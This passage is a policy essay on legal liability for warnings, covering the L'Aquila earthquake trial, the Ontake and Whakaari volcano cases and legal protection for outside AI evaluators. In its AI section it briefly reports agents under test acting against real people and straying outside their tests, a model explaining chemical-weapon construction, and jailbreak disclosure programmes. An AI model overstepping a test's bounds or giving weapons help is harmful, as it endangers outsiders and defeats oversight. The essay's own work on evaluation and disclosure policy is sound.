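People still disagree about whether the scientists should have corrected the reassurance once they knew about it. They knew that people were frightened, and a few sentences to a reporter might have been enough. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal verdict was right because the scientists' analysis was technically correct and she saw nothing criminally negligent in it. But she also said that a correct prediction is not a good one if people don't use it correctly, and that seismologists have to take responsibility for how others pass on their information. Her view seems the fairest. The scientists' silence was a professional failure, but to treat it as manslaughter, a court would need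 a clear legal duty to speak and proof that speaking would have saved particular people.

### The cost to the defendants and the effect on experts

The legal proceedings lasted about five years. The first judgment permanently barred all seven from public service and ordered them to pay about $10.2 million in costs and damages, according to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014). None of them had to go to prison while they appealed, and De Bernardinis's suspended sentence meant he would serve time only if he committed another crime. After the appeal, Barberi told reporters that he was "embittered but relieved", according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. Blitz Quotidiano describes the bereaved families' disappointment at the Supreme Court, where some of their lawyers were survivors of the earthquake.

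The members of the Major Risks Commission resigned together in protest at the 2012 verdict. Its head, Luciano Maiani, said they could no longer advise the state calmly and efficiently. They withdrew their resignations within days because another series of earthquakes was under way in the Pollino mountains in southern Italy. The authorities kept the public there accurately informed, and the verdict may have made the commission more careful about what it told people.

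There is less evidence about experts in general. Cocco and colleagues write that the verdict had a "tremendous impact" on how scientists give their opinions to decision-makers and society, but this is an observation by people close to the case, not a count of warnings before and after the verdict. Such a count would be hard to produce because advice that experts withhold leaves no record.

Some lawyers expected the opposite problem, too many warnings. Domenico Notaro argues in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017) that the Supreme Court stretched the law of negligence. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake, yet they convicted an official for not taking its possibility into account. They tried to limit the rule to concrete rather than hypothetical risks. They also rejected an earlier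 ruling on the deadly 1998 mudslides at Sarno, under which officials had to assume the worst imaginable outcome. Notaro doubts that these limits will hold in a field where so little is certain, and thinks officials will protect themselves by being too cautious.

But De Bernardinis could have met the court's standard without raising alarm by saying that nobody can predict earthquakes, that a strong one was unlikely but possible, and that people who usually went outside after a tremor should keep doing so. The ruling may create a stronger temptation to say nothing, because it sets a high standard for officials who inform the public, and an official who declines every interview can't fall short of it. If the authorities had kept silent, the city would have had only Giuliani's predictions to go by, which was roughly the problem the meeting of 31 March was supposed to solve.

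### What the earthquake commission proposed

The international commission released its main recommendations in October 2009, well before the trial. Jordan and colleagues distinguish a prediction, which is a definite statement that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given area and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. A forecast can be useful even when the probability is low.

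Raising an alarm whenever the probability of a large earthquake passes some threshold would turn a forecast into a prediction. But large earthquakes are so improbable on any given day that every threshold leads to many false alarms or misses. If the probability rose to 0.5% a day during a series of tremors, an alarm at that level would be false about 199 times out of 200, and people would learn more from the probability itself.

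The same invented figure shows how a forecast could have helped the people of L'Aquila make their own choices. A 0.5% chance of a destructive earthquake is too low to justify emptying a city. But suppose someone in a fragile old house has a 1 in 20 chance of dying if the earthquake comes. Their risk for the day is 1 in 4,000, so sleeping in the car for a night is a reasonable precaution, and "no danger" was bad advice for them. Someone in a well-built modern house might have a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in the same earthquake. Their risk for the day is 1 in 400,000, so they can reasonably stay in bed, and the same advice was almost harmless to them.

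The commission therefore wanted the authorities to publish short-term probabilities continually, in quiet periods as well as in crises, because it had seen rumours and amateur predictions spread when official information was missing. It recommended that experts test the forecasting models against later earthquakes and compare them with simpler models. It also recommended that agencies standardise their alert procedures and decide in advance what probability triggers each alert level by weighing costs against benefits, much as in the cost–loss rule. An official in De Bernardinis's position would then have had a current probability and an agreed response to report, and would not have needed to improvise on camera. The commission also wanted agencies to use social science research on public communication.

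These proposals had gaps. The commission admitted that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts protect people better than long-term measures such as building codes. None of the six countries it surveyed had a complete national system. Its independence was also questionable, because Bertolaso appointed its members, and the officials who briefed them at the start included Mauro Dolce, later one of the seven defendants. But its main advice, to publish the probabilities, would have exposed the department to more criticism. Italy, New Zealand and the United States have since built systems that produce such forecasts.

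## How have courts judged late or missing volcano warnings?

Courts in Japan and New Zealand have not made anyone pay for leaving a volcano's alert level too low. A Japanese district court came close to doing so after the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake, but an appeal court overturned its finding. In New Zealand, the volcano-monitoring institute GNS Science paid a fine in a case that followed the 2019 eruption of Whakaari, but only for lacking a reliable way to tell the helicopter pilots it hired what it knew about the danger.

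### Seventeen days at Mount Ontake

Mount Ontake erupted on 27 September 2014, killing 58 people and leaving five missing. The alert was at Level 1, the lowest of five. The Japan Meteorological Agency had written criteria for moving to Level 2, which requires people to keep away from the crater. The signs it listed included 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day. The Tokyo High Court's judgment, which Courts of Japan has published in full, describes what the agency saw and did that month.

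| September 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52 volcanic earthquakes |
| 11 | 85 volcanic earthquakes |
| 14 | One low-frequency earthquake |
| 16 | Two low-frequency earthquakes |
| 17 | Staff email a professor and others that they do not plan to raise the level unless activity changes further |
| 24 | Two low-frequency earthquakes |
| 25 | A weekly meeting discusses whether the mountain is swelling |
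| 27 | First volcanic tremor, then the eruption |

The list included volcanic tremor but not low-frequency earthquakes, although the two have the same cause. Nobody who received the email of 17 September objected. The professor later testified that the email had made him uneasy but he did not know enough to argue with it.

The evidence of swelling was faint. Two satellite positioning stations had each moved 7 mm in a month, apparently away from the summit, but one of them had also moved 6 mm in the same direction during the same weeks of 2013. The station closest to the summit had moved only 2 mm, and not outwards. Those at the meeting decided that they could not call this a real movement of the ground, and the alert stayed at Level 1.

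### A breach without damages

Injured hikers and the families of the dead sued the state. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports that 32 plaintiffs sought 376 million yen (about $2.5 million). They argued that the criteria left the staff no choice, because many of the staff were not experts in volcanology and the agency had written the criteria so that different people would reach the same answer. The plaintiffs said the agency therefore had to raise the alert to Level 2 by the early morning of 12 September, after two days with more than 50 earthquakes. They also sued Nagano Prefecture, which had not repaired its broken seismometer at the summit.

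In July 2022, a branch of the Nagano District Court found that the agency's officials had breached their duty of care by keeping the alert at Level 1 without properly considering data that may have pointed to an eruption. But the court awarded no damages because it reasoned that the authorities could not have closed the mountain in time even if the agency had raised the level.

Whether a higher alert level could have helped depends on when the duty to raise it began. The court apparently dated the duty from the meeting of 25 September, two days before the eruption. If it had accepted the plaintiffs' date of 12 September, the authorities would have had 15 days to act, and the court would have found it much harder to say that nothing could have helped.

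### "Markedly unreasonable"

On 21 October 2024, the Tokyo High Court dismissed the plaintiffs' appeal and overturned the finding of a breach. The court started from a note in the margin of the criteria, which said that they were a guide and that staff should also use other data to make an overall judgement. The judges concluded that 50 earthquakes did not automatically lead to Level 2 and that the decision was left to expert discretion.

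They therefore applied a lenient test. Leaving the level unchanged would be unlawful only if the decision went beyond the permitted limits and was markedly unreasonable. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, courts must judge this in light of the volcanology of the time, the purpose of the relevant laws and the nature of the officials' task. A decision can fail the test if officials ignored something important, gave too much weight to something irrelevant or misjudged what they did consider, but only if the result was markedly unreasonable. The time officials spent on the decision doesn't matter in itself. The High Court deleted the Nagano court's remark that staff had discussed the possible swelling for only 15 to 20 minutes.

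The judges then compared September 2014 with earlier activity at Ontake. Before the 2007 eruption, the daily count of earthquakes had reached 164, almost twice the 2014 peak, and the volcano erupted about two months later. In 1988 and 1992, the count had passed 50 without an eruption. The plaintiffs replied that only passing 50 mattered, and that a higher count did not make an eruption more likely. One expert witness agreed but did not explain why, and the judges could not tell whether volcanologists had believed this before the 2014 eruption or worked it out afterwards.

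They were similarly careful about hindsight when the plaintiffs pointed out that Ontake had followed a known pattern, in which a burst of earthquakes dies down, low-frequency earthquakes or tremor begin, and the volcano erupts. Volcanoes often go through the first two stages without erupting, and nobody had found a way to tell in advance which would erupt.

The court accepted that by 25 September raising the level was a perfectly reasonable option, and it did not say that Level 1 was the right choice. The cost–loss rule suggests that raising the level was better. The judgment mentions four episodes in which Ontake had 50 or more earthquakes in a day, and two of them ended in an eruption. Four episodes are very few, and one of the eruptions was presumably small, because the court could give only an estimated date for it. But even a one-in-ten chance of an eruption seems enough to keep hikers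 away from a crater for a few weeks. The High Court's test allows officials to make the worse choice as long as a competent person could have made it.

Two parts of the court's reasoning are hard to reconcile. The plaintiffs argued that the agency should have considered that it was still hiking season. The judges answered that the warnings exist to protect whoever is near the crater, so the number of people there should hardly affect the warning level, which depends mainly on how likely an eruption is. Yet they also wrote that anyone choosing between an ordinary forecast and a warning must naturally consider how much harm the event would do. An eruption does far more harm when many people are on the mountain.

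The judges also held that a swelling that nobody could rule out did not oblige the agency to warn, because it was not an observed sign of an eruption. This is a sensible limit on a legal duty, because almost nothing can be ruled out at an active volcano. Under the cost–loss rule, though, a doubtful sign can justify an inexpensive precaution.

The court did agree with the plaintiffs that volcanic warnings are meant to protect the lives of the particular people in danger, as well as to inform the public. The Japanese state could therefore be liable if an official kept the warning level down on markedly unreasonable grounds. But the prefecture owed hikers no duty to maintain its seismometers, because the law only required local governments to make an effort to provide such equipment.

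### New criteria for Ontake

No Supreme Court decision in the case appears to be public, so the High Court's test is the latest authority. After the eruption, the agency changed the criteria that the court interpreted. It deleted the note about overall judgement, and any one sign on the list now leads to Level 2.

In May 2025 the Japan Meteorological Agency added another trigger to its alert-level criteria for Ontake, 100 earthquakes in ten days. According to *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点*, the agency's notice of the main changes, Ontake had between a few and about 30 earthquakes a day from about December 2024, and in January there was tremor and the ground tilted. The old trigger of 50 earthquakes in a day missed this build-up because the daily count never got that high. The agency also began to count the 50 earthquakes over any 24 hours, so a burst that straddles midnight is no longer split between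 two days.

Deleting the note would have mattered a great deal in 2014. The new trigger would not have, because the old one had already been met twice. The deletion also removed the agency's best legal defence, because an official who saw 52 earthquakes today and stayed at Level 1 could no longer say that the number was only a guide. The current rule will lead to more false alarms, since it would have required Level 2 in both 1988 and 1992.

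### Whakaari and the duty to the public

Whakaari is a volcanic island off New Zealand's coast that was popular with tourists. GNS Science raised the island's alert from Level 1 to Level 2 on 18 November 2019. 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption* (2023) reports that GNS scientists voted on 9 December to keep the alert at Level 2. The volcano erupted at 2:11 that afternoon with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

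WorkSafe New Zealand, the workplace safety regulator, charged 13 parties in November 2020. Most were tour companies or people connected with the island's owner, but two were public bodies, GNS Science and the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA). GNS Science faced two charges, one over its duty to the public and one over its duty to the helicopter pilots who flew its scientists to the island.

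The charge about the public failed because of a ruling in NEMA's case. WorkSafe accused NEMA of failing to coordinate with GNS Science and the company that managed the island, and of failing to tell the public about the risk. It relied on a law that requires organisations to protect "other persons" from risks arising from their work. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v National Emergency Management Agency*, Judge Thomas (2022) decided that this duty covers the activity of working but not what the work produces. It would cover a roofer dropping a tile on a passer-by, for example, but not the roof leaking a year later. NEMA had sent nobody to Whakaari, so at most the product of its work, its advice, was defective.

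Thomas had good reasons to read "other persons" narrowly, even though the words could easily include tourists and WorkSafe's reading was the plainer one. The law is mainly meant to protect workers and workplaces. It also allows convictions without proof of intent and forbids insurance against its fines. Thomas thought Parliament would have debated the matter openly if it had wanted to impose such a duty on everyone whose products might hurt the public.

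Thomas said he was not deciding whether NEMA had done its job: "It may have, it may not have." In RNZ's *Dismissed charge against NEMA erodes charge against GNS*, the law professor Simon Connell asked whether anybody else would answer that question. In October 2022, WorkSafe offered no evidence on the equivalent charge against GNS Science, and Thomas dismissed it too. In *Primary charge dismissed* (2022), GNS Science said the result matched its view of its legal obligations.

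New Zealand's criminal courts therefore never decided whether Level 2 was too low or whether GNS Science had explained it well enough. A coroner has since taken up some of these questions. When the first phase of the inquest ended in November 2025, the families' lawyer asked whether tours at Level 2 had ever been appropriate (RNZ, 2025). The second phase, in 2026, covers how people communicated the risk. Tourism Ticker (2026) reported in September that a tour operator had relied too heavily on the alert levels when deciding whether to run tours.

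### What GNS Science admitted

The remaining charge concerned how GNS Science prepared pilots for trips to the island, in which WorkSafe's investigation had found a fault. It had nothing to do with the eruption. Nobody working for GNS Science was on the island that day, and the Rotorua Daily Post dates the institute's last trip there to 4 December.

Before each visit, GNS Science assessed the risk in detail to decide whether its scientists could go and which parts of the island they should avoid. These assessments went far beyond the alert levels and bulletins it published. The hired pilots had to wait on the island while the scientists worked, because there was no other quick way off. But GNS Science had no formal process for sharing the assessments with the pilots.

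GNS Science shared information with pilots informally, in conversations before or during each trip that scientists and pilots called tailgate meetings. It claimed that pilots sometimes received the full information this way, but accepted that at other times they probably did not. Nobody kept records, so the court could not establish how often pilots had not received the full information. In 2012, after a near miss in Tongariro National Park, consultants had recommended that GNS Science assess the risks to its helicopter pilots.

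GNS Science pleaded guilty in May 2023 to a reduced charge with a maximum fine of 500,000 New Zealand dollars. Judge Thomas (2024), in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*, set a starting point of $90,000. He counted the tailgate meetings in the institute's favour, along with the fact that the helicopter companies ran their own tours and had to assess the risks themselves. He counted against it that there had been 25 trips in 2019 alone and that a formal process would have been "straightforward, inexpensive". He then took off 20% for the guilty plea and another 20% for the institute's clean safety record, cooperation and public service, which left a fine of $54,000.

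GNS Science pointed out that the fine would come out of the budget for its scientific work. Judge Thomas replied that the public interest in holding even important public bodies to account outweighed that concern. GNS Science accepted in its *Whakaari update* that it should have exchanged information with the helicopter operators in a more structured way.

### American government forecasters

A United States court would probably dismiss a claim like the Ontake plaintiffs' without examining the earthquake counts. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but it exempts decisions that involve discretion, even if an official abused that discretion. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in Berkovitz v. United States, the exemption applies if the official had no binding rule to follow and the decision was of a kind that can involve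 policy judgment, such as how to use a limited budget.

The best-known weather case is Brown v. United States. In November 1980 a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast caught lobster boats off New England, and several fishermen died. The wind sensor on a government weather buoy had been faulty. A trial judge awarded damages to the families, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1986, holding that the government had discretion over how to run and maintain its forecasting system. Japanese judges reached a similar result in the case of the broken seismometer on Ontake, though for a different reason.

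The immunity has limits. In Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines (1967), an appeals court held the government liable after air traffic controllers failed to tell an approaching crew that visibility at the airport had dropped. The controllers only had to pass on a measurement, which required no forecasting.

None of these cases was about a volcano. KQED's *What Can We Learn from the Italian Earthquake Trial?* cites the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr., who argues that the precedents protecting meteorologists look strong for scientific forecasting in general. That seems right for federal scientists who use judgement to choose an alert level, but we can infer little from it about scientists who work for a state or a private company, because the federal law does not cover them.

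### What courts excused and what they punished

The courts were forgiving when experts had to interpret ambiguous data. They were stricter when somebody had relevant information and did not pass it on to the people who needed it, such as GNS Science's pilots and the crew in the Ingham case. Italy's courts also punished the official who told the people of L'Aquila that there was no danger. People can pass on a risk assessment and avoid untrue reassurances without being able to predict eruptions, so it is fair to expect both even of those whose forecasts often fail.

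The duty to share information still depended on who would receive it. GNS Science had to inform the pilots because it had hired them and they waited on the island for its scientists. Its detailed assessments would presumably have been at least as useful to the tourists, who were on the same island, but the workplace law gave tourists no right to see them. An organisation that wants only to avoid prosecution could therefore brief its contractors thoroughly and tell the public very little.

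The three countries also differ in how much the public learns when an expert body wins in court. The Ontake plaintiffs lost, but the agency had to produce its emails and explain its meetings, and witnesses had to answer questions. The case against NEMA ended before anyone tested whether NEMA had done its job. In the United States, immunity can end a case just as early. A country that shields forecasters from court cases needs another way to find out what went wrong, such as an independent inquiry or an inquest like New Zealand's.

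When courts protect an agency's discretion, they also reward vague rules. The Japanese agency won in court because of the note in the margin, and in the United States a binding instruction can take a decision outside the exemption. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell any agency to call its triggers a guide. The Japan Meteorological Agency did the opposite after 63 people had died or disappeared, which gave hikers a clearer promise but weakened the agency's own legal protection.

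## What legal protection do AI evaluators need?

A developer can sue an outside evaluator that warns about its model, or cut off the evaluator's access without going to court. An evaluator that finds something alarming and keeps quiet risks very little. Evaluators therefore need some protection when they warn in good faith. But blanket immunity would also protect an evaluator that carelessly tells the public a model is safe or recklessly accuses a developer of hiding a weapon.

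### Who could sue, and for what

| What the evaluator does | Legal basis for a claim | Real or realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals confidential information | Contract or trade-secret law | A tester tells a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model |
| Tests a model without permission | Terms of service, computer-misuse law or copyright law | A researcher tries to get weapons advice from a public chatbot |
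| Publishes a damaging claim | Defamation or product disparagement | Bose sued over a magazine's review of its loudspeakers |
| Passes on market-sensitive news | Insider-trading law | A tester tells a friend at an investment fund that a listed company will delay its model |
| Gives a false reassurance | Negligence | A shopper sued the publisher whose seal was on her slippery shoes |
| Harms outsiders during a test | Negligence or computer-misuse law | AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026 |

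Confidentiality agreements probably restrict evaluators more than anything else on this list. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Participants must sign agreements that cover everything they find, and Anthropic's applies even after the company has fixed the flaw. They therefore can't freely report a flaw to a government, or to another developer whose model has it too. Anthropic set up a much more open programme for jailbreaks related to hacking after the US government restricted Fable 5. Anyone can report a flaw without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. Secrecy is easier to justify for biology, but it shouldn't stop a researcher from telling a government.

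Many safety tests also break the developer's terms of service, because the tester deliberately asks for things that the terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains which American laws a developer could use against testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in court that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by overturning the conviction of a police officer who had misused a database he was entitled to search. Breaking a website's terms is therefore probably not hacking in itself, but it is uncertain how a court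 would treat a prompt that tricks a model.

A developer that loses money because of a warning could sue for defamation, which concerns its reputation, or for product disparagement, which concerns what it sells. In 1970 the American magazine Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". A trial judge found this false because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because its publisher had neither lied nor recklessly disregarded the truth. That rule protects an honest evaluator well, but the final ruling came 14 years after the review. English law protects speakers less, because they usually have to prove that the claim was true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest.

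Insider-trading law matters when a listed company owns the model. A tester who learns that a dangerous result will delay Google's next model must not trade on the news or tip off a friend who then trades on it. American law generally punishes tippers only if they gain something, so a report to a government institute should be safe, but doing a friend a favour can count as a gain.

False reassurance led to the only conviction that survived the L'Aquila appeals, and testers of ordinary products can be liable for it too. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping after she slipped on a vinyl floor in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The court reasoned that a company owes buyers reasonable care when it endorses products for its own profit. By that logic, an evaluator that sells safety certificates to developers faces more legal risk than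 one that publishes free research.

AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions, but people hurt in a worse incident could sue the evaluator for negligence, which depends on what a careful tester would have foreseen. After the incidents of 2026, hardly any evaluator could claim that it did not foresee an agent straying outside its test. An evaluator whose agent attacks a stranger by accident is unlikely to have committed a computer-misuse crime, because those crimes generally require intent.

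### Pressure without a lawsuit

Developers can usually penalize an evaluator without going to court, by suspending their account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had done this during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

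Longpre's team gathered from informal discussions with colleagues that researchers were choosing less sensitive problems and sometimes sharing findings only with close contacts. The team admitted that it had heard only from people who chose to do safety research, so it may have understated how many people the risks deterred. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists lost access and legal threats among the risks evaluators still face, and notes that protections are uneven.

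Financial pressure and subpoenas can also discourage evaluators from issuing warnings. An evaluator funded by developers' fees may lose its income after a warning, and one funded by donations may depend on people who own shares in the companies it tests. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, in connection with its legal fight with Elon Musk. Both are campaign groups, but a developer could also subpoena an evaluator's emails and draft reports.

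The cost of defending a lawsuit can deter an evaluator from issuing a warning even if it would certainly win the case. Suppose a public warning that turns out to be false has a 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit, which would cost $1 million to defend (these numbers are invented). If the evaluator thinks the danger has a 25% chance of being real, its expected legal cost is 75% × 5% × $1 million, or $37,500. Staying silent has no legal cost, because no general law requires an outside evaluator to issue a warning.

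California lets people who are sued for speaking on public issues ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit early and make the plaintiff pay their legal fees. The EU adopted a narrower rule in 2024 for cross-border cases. If a rule like California's cut the evaluator's average bill to $100,000, the expected cost would fall to $3,750. These rules help less against a claim for breach of confidentiality, because the evaluator has promised to keep quiet.

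### Who has protection now

Staff at AI developers see the most, but their legal protection is patchy. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They argue that the law gave him little protection, because most US protections for private-sector workers cover only reports of lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal.

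California's SB 53 goes further by protecting some employees who report a danger. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

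SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover outside evaluators. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the protection as covering employees of frontier developers, and someone at Apollo Research who tests an OpenAI model works for Apollo, not OpenAI. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given evaluators a more secure role in the regulatory system.

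European law gives outsiders more protection. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, subcontractors and the people who work for them, as well as employees. It shields them from claims such as defamation and breach of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and that they needed to reveal it. They normally have to report to an authority before going public, unless the danger is imminent. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act, so a contracted tester who learned that a developer had hidden a serious incident should qualify. A tester who found a dangerous capability that broke no rule probably would not, and neither would someone with no connection to the developer who tested a public chatbot at home.

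The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes scores for evaluators' qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. The scores could make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly firm, but they would not help an evaluator if a developer sued.

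Members of the EU's scientific panel, which can send qualified alerts about dangerous models, serve in a personal capacity and can't delegate their responsibilities under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The regulation's articles on their appointment, pay, independence and confidentiality do not indemnify them for legal costs. EU officials have immunity for what they do in their jobs, but it is unclear whether this extends to panel members, who are outside experts.

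Panel members probably face little risk while an alert stays private and a majority of the panel has voted for it. The risk would grow if news of the alert leaked and the developer lost a large contract. Members receive a fee only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they apparently receive nothing for preparing an alert on their own initiative. A member who publishes confidential details after the Commission ignores an alert can lose their seat.

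Government evaluators have the strongest protection. In the United States, federal law generally stops people from suing a federal employee personally for negligence at work. They have to sue the government instead, but it has kept its immunity from claims for libel and misrepresentation, and from claims over discretionary decisions, the immunity that protects its weather forecasters. If CAISI, the federal AI evaluator, carelessly declared a model safe, the victims of an attack using it might be unable to sue either CAISI's staff or the government. In the UK, people can sue the government for its staff's negligence, but anyone suing over AISI's work would first have to persuade a court that AISI owed them a duty of care.

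### Promises from developers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would not sue anybody who does research in good faith and follows published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under the DMCA and waive its terms of service for that research. If somebody else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also hear appeals and restore any account it had suspended unfairly.

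In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop and delete it. They would qualify for protection based on their conduct, judged afterwards, so a criminal could not escape by claiming to do research. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the developer not be the sole judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had reserved that power for themselves in narrower promises.

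It is harder to tell a researcher from an attacker while the test is still running, because both type the same requests. The proposal would let universities and non-profits approve researchers and make those institutions responsible for any misuse. The safe harbour would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution. In some countries, asking a model to produce certain images is a crime, and only a government can promise not to prosecute. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but testing whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a virus may not count as security research.

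More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also backed the idea. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that such promises might not clearly apply to jailbreaks. They also found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

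In their later work on flaw reporting, Longpre and Appel ask developers not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. They also propose letting researchers report flaws anonymously. Neither measure helps much with tests of unreleased models, which an evaluator can access only by signing a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbour in that contract to cover the agreed tests and any report made through the agreed process. The reasoning is that evaluators who fear a lawsuit may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

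That contract could still silence an evaluator if the agreed process allowed reports only to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that every confidentiality agreement should permit people to tell governments and any other developer whose model has the same flaw. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, but would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret. These terms would place very little burden on developers, who could adopt them without waiting for a legislature.

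A developer's promise not to sue binds only the developer, so members of the public can still sue an evaluator who carelessly reassures them that a model is safe. The promise is less effective against reckless accusations, because a researcher could follow every rule about testing and then wildly exaggerate the result. The rules would therefore need to cover what researchers claim as well as how they test.

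### What the American bills would change

Members of Congress have put forward several proposals that affect evaluators, and Anthropic has circulated one of its own.

| Proposal | Main effect on evaluators |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check models, and the government must approve a release |
| FRONTIER Act | The government licenses independent organisations to check developers |
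| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal evaluators can request developers' internal figures on AI-driven research |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Developers' employees and independent contractors can report dangers |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators must report imminent risks within 72 hours |

None of these is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The first four mainly concern access and supervision. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act as saying that it "brings in an outside set of eyes". A law that puts testers inside companies would remove the threat that worries evaluators most, but this bill's testers would be government staff, who already have the best legal protection. The bill would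 also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model escaped because of an outside evaluator's faulty set-up, the developer would presumably try to recover what it had paid from the evaluator.

The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a narrower form of guaranteed access, in which CAISI could ask a developer for its own measurements of how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The White House is moving faster than Congress on outside testing. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This requirement guarantees work for auditors as a group, but a developer can still avoid any auditor that has embarrassed it.

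Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, led by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, welcomes the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Revocation punishes bad work without a lawsuit, but its effect depends on which mistakes the regulator notices, and those will mostly be false alarms if the regulator hears mainly from developers.

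The whistleblower bill would not protect most outside evaluators, even if they saw a developer hide a bad result from regulators. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that testers at an independent organisation usually have no contract of their own with the developer, so they would not count as its employees or contractors. The proposed remedy is to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

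Financial law had a similar gap. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected staff who reported fraud at listed companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covered contractors' employees.

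Gitau and colleagues also object to wording in the AI bill that protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. A company could defeat a claim by pointing to almost any response, however weak. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The AI bill protects only people who reasonably believe what they report, so it would not cover a reckless accusation. It also would not protect someone who carelessly says a model is safe, because that is not a report of a danger.

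Anthropic's draft AI safety bill comes closest to a duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that critics complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise it. The duty would also miss many useful warnings, because it is hard to call some alarming risks imminent, such as a 25% chance that a model could help a novice make a virus.

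### Rules for deciding who pays

Three hypothetical evaluators show how the possible liability rules differ. The first sends the private notice from the biology example, with its 25% estimate, and the model turns out to be harmless. The second sees a model fail 30 attempts at an attack and tells the public that the model is safe. The third announces, without testing a model, that its developer is hiding a biological weapon.

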